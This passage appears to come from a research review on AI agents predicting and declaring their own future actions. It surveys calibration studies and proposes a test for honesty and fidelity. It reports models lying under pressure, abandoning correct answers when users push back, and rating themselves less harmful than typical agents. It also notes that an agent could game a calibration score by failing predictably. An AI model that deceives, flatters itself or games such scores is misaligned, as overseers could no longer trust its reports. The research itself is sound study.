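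The 45.9% is probably too high, because the checker tends to flag harmless replies. If human graders' corrections applied throughout, the rate would still be at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the mix of requests. The researchers wrote 52% of the requests themselves, partly because real chat logs contained almost none. Voice-assistant commands from an existing dataset failed 26.2% of the time, while requests to remember something for next time failed 82% of the time. The frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged its own replies, so its low rate is also somewhat uncertain.

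### Can a model forecast its own behaviour?

To make a calibrated declaration, an agent must predict its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well 12 models do this, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 that they did not track them at all.

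| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

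The models seem reasonably good at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but poor at predicting how they differ from one another. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical agent. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

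Showing a model its own past results raised its correlation to 0.19, but an outside model shown the same results reached 0.28. This supports Grice's view that agents need a track record to predict themselves. Training a model on its own record helped with the behaviours in the training data, but it also changed those behaviours, so the model partly learned to describe how it behaved before the training.

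These are predictions of general tendencies, and predicting the next action from a fresh plan can be much easier. In *When Agents Lie*, GPT-5.2's private plan matched its final action in 99.9% of cases in the bill game. In the volunteering game, it matched in about 54%, little better than a coin toss, because GPT-5.2 often reacted to the other agents' announcements. So even with perfect access to its own plan, a model may need a good forecast of its partners' behavior to predict its own action.

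Models are also overconfident about finishing tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but 22% of its solutions were correct. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

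Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the error. For GPT, rescaling the original estimates worked even better, reducing the average calibration error to 0.01. A van makes the same correction when it treats a robot's "90%" as 65%. But rescaling doesn't help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. GPT gave a correct solution a higher estimate than an incorrect one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

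Estimates made during the work drifted in a predictable direction. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell almost as much on failed tasks as on successful ones. Its early estimates were overconfident relative to its later ones, by the test for revised declarations described earlier. The later estimates were too low, since Claude succeeded 27% of the time.

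### Announcements with a probability attached

A few experiments combine an action with a probability. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and its estimate of the probability that it would eventually complete the task. Training rewarded it for completing the task and for a good Brier score on that estimate.

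The average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. An agent that controls the outcome could improve its calibration score by failing predictably, but this agent completed as many tasks as before. It mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task.

These are still not intent declarations. The probability is for the final outcome, not for whether the agent will do what it says next. The agent also acts immediately, so there is no lead time, and no other agent receives the figure. An agent trained this way has therefore had no incentive to exaggerate.

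In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), the model is given an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and predicts what probabilities it will assign to them after reasoning step by step. This is closer to a declaration of future action in one respect, because the model is predicting its own choice, but it predicts another statement, not an action.

A single test could measure honesty, fidelity and calibration by adding probabilities to the sequence of plan, announcement and action:

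1. Each agent privately states a probability for every action open to it. The testers grade this forecast with a proper scoring rule and don't show it to the other agents.
2. Each agent publicly declares a set of actions and a coverage level, such as "I will contribute 3 to 5 tokens, 90%".
3. Each agent chooses an action. Software then replaces it with another at a known rate, such as 5%, which stands in for the pushchairs and slow motors that a robot meets. The log records both the chosen and the executed action.
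4. The testers restart the game from just after the declarations and repeat it many times.

Comparing the coverage level with the private forecast for the same set tests honesty. The chosen action tests fidelity, and the executed actions over many repeats test calibration. The results could look like this:

| Private forecast | Public coverage level | Observed rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
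| 90% | 90% | 90% | Honest and calibrated |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Honest but overconfident |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | Knows the odds and exaggerates |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | Dishonest, although the declaration came true |

An experiment that records only the announcement and the action cannot tell the second row from the third.

Testers can restart a language-model agent and repeat the same situation, which they can't do with a robot on a street. A hundred repetitions would estimate a 90% probability to within about six percentage points, so testers could check a single declaration. Existing results suggest that repetition matters. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* asked every question five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action all five times in 93% of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22%. An announcement that names one action leaves out most of that variation.

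Some runs of the test should leave out the private forecast, because stating it may change what the agent does. Other runs should leave out the public declaration, to show how much it influences the other agents. The testers should also ask a different model for the same forecast, because Blandfort and Pawar found that a good prediction need not reflect self-knowledge. They should also vary how much an agent gains from being believed.

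The grade on the private forecast has to be small compared with the payoffs in the game, or agents will act to make their forecasts come true. Even then, the forecast is only a second report, so an agent that gave the same false number privately and publicly would look honest.

### Fields for intent in agent protocols

The main protocols for connecting software agents were not designed for declarations of future action. In Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its skills and reports the state of each task, such as "working" or "completed". This is status sharing in the classes used for cooperative driving. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools. A tool's description can warn that the tool may delete data, but the warning does not cover when an agent will use the tool. In their 2025 versions, neither protocol has a standard field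 for an agent's next action, its time window or its probability.

An older standard, the library of message types published in 2002 by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), came closer. It includes an "agree" message, which an agent uses to state that it intends to perform a particular action once a given condition holds, but the message has no coverage level.

Developers can already put a declaration in free text or in Agent2Agent's optional extensions, but both sides then have to agree on what it means. The mixed groups in the bill game suggest that developers can't assume this agreement. A standard field would need to specify whether the message is a forecast, an intention or a promise, and when it expires. For a promise about later action, the field could also include a reference to the task scheduled to fulfil it, so that the receiver can check that the task exists.
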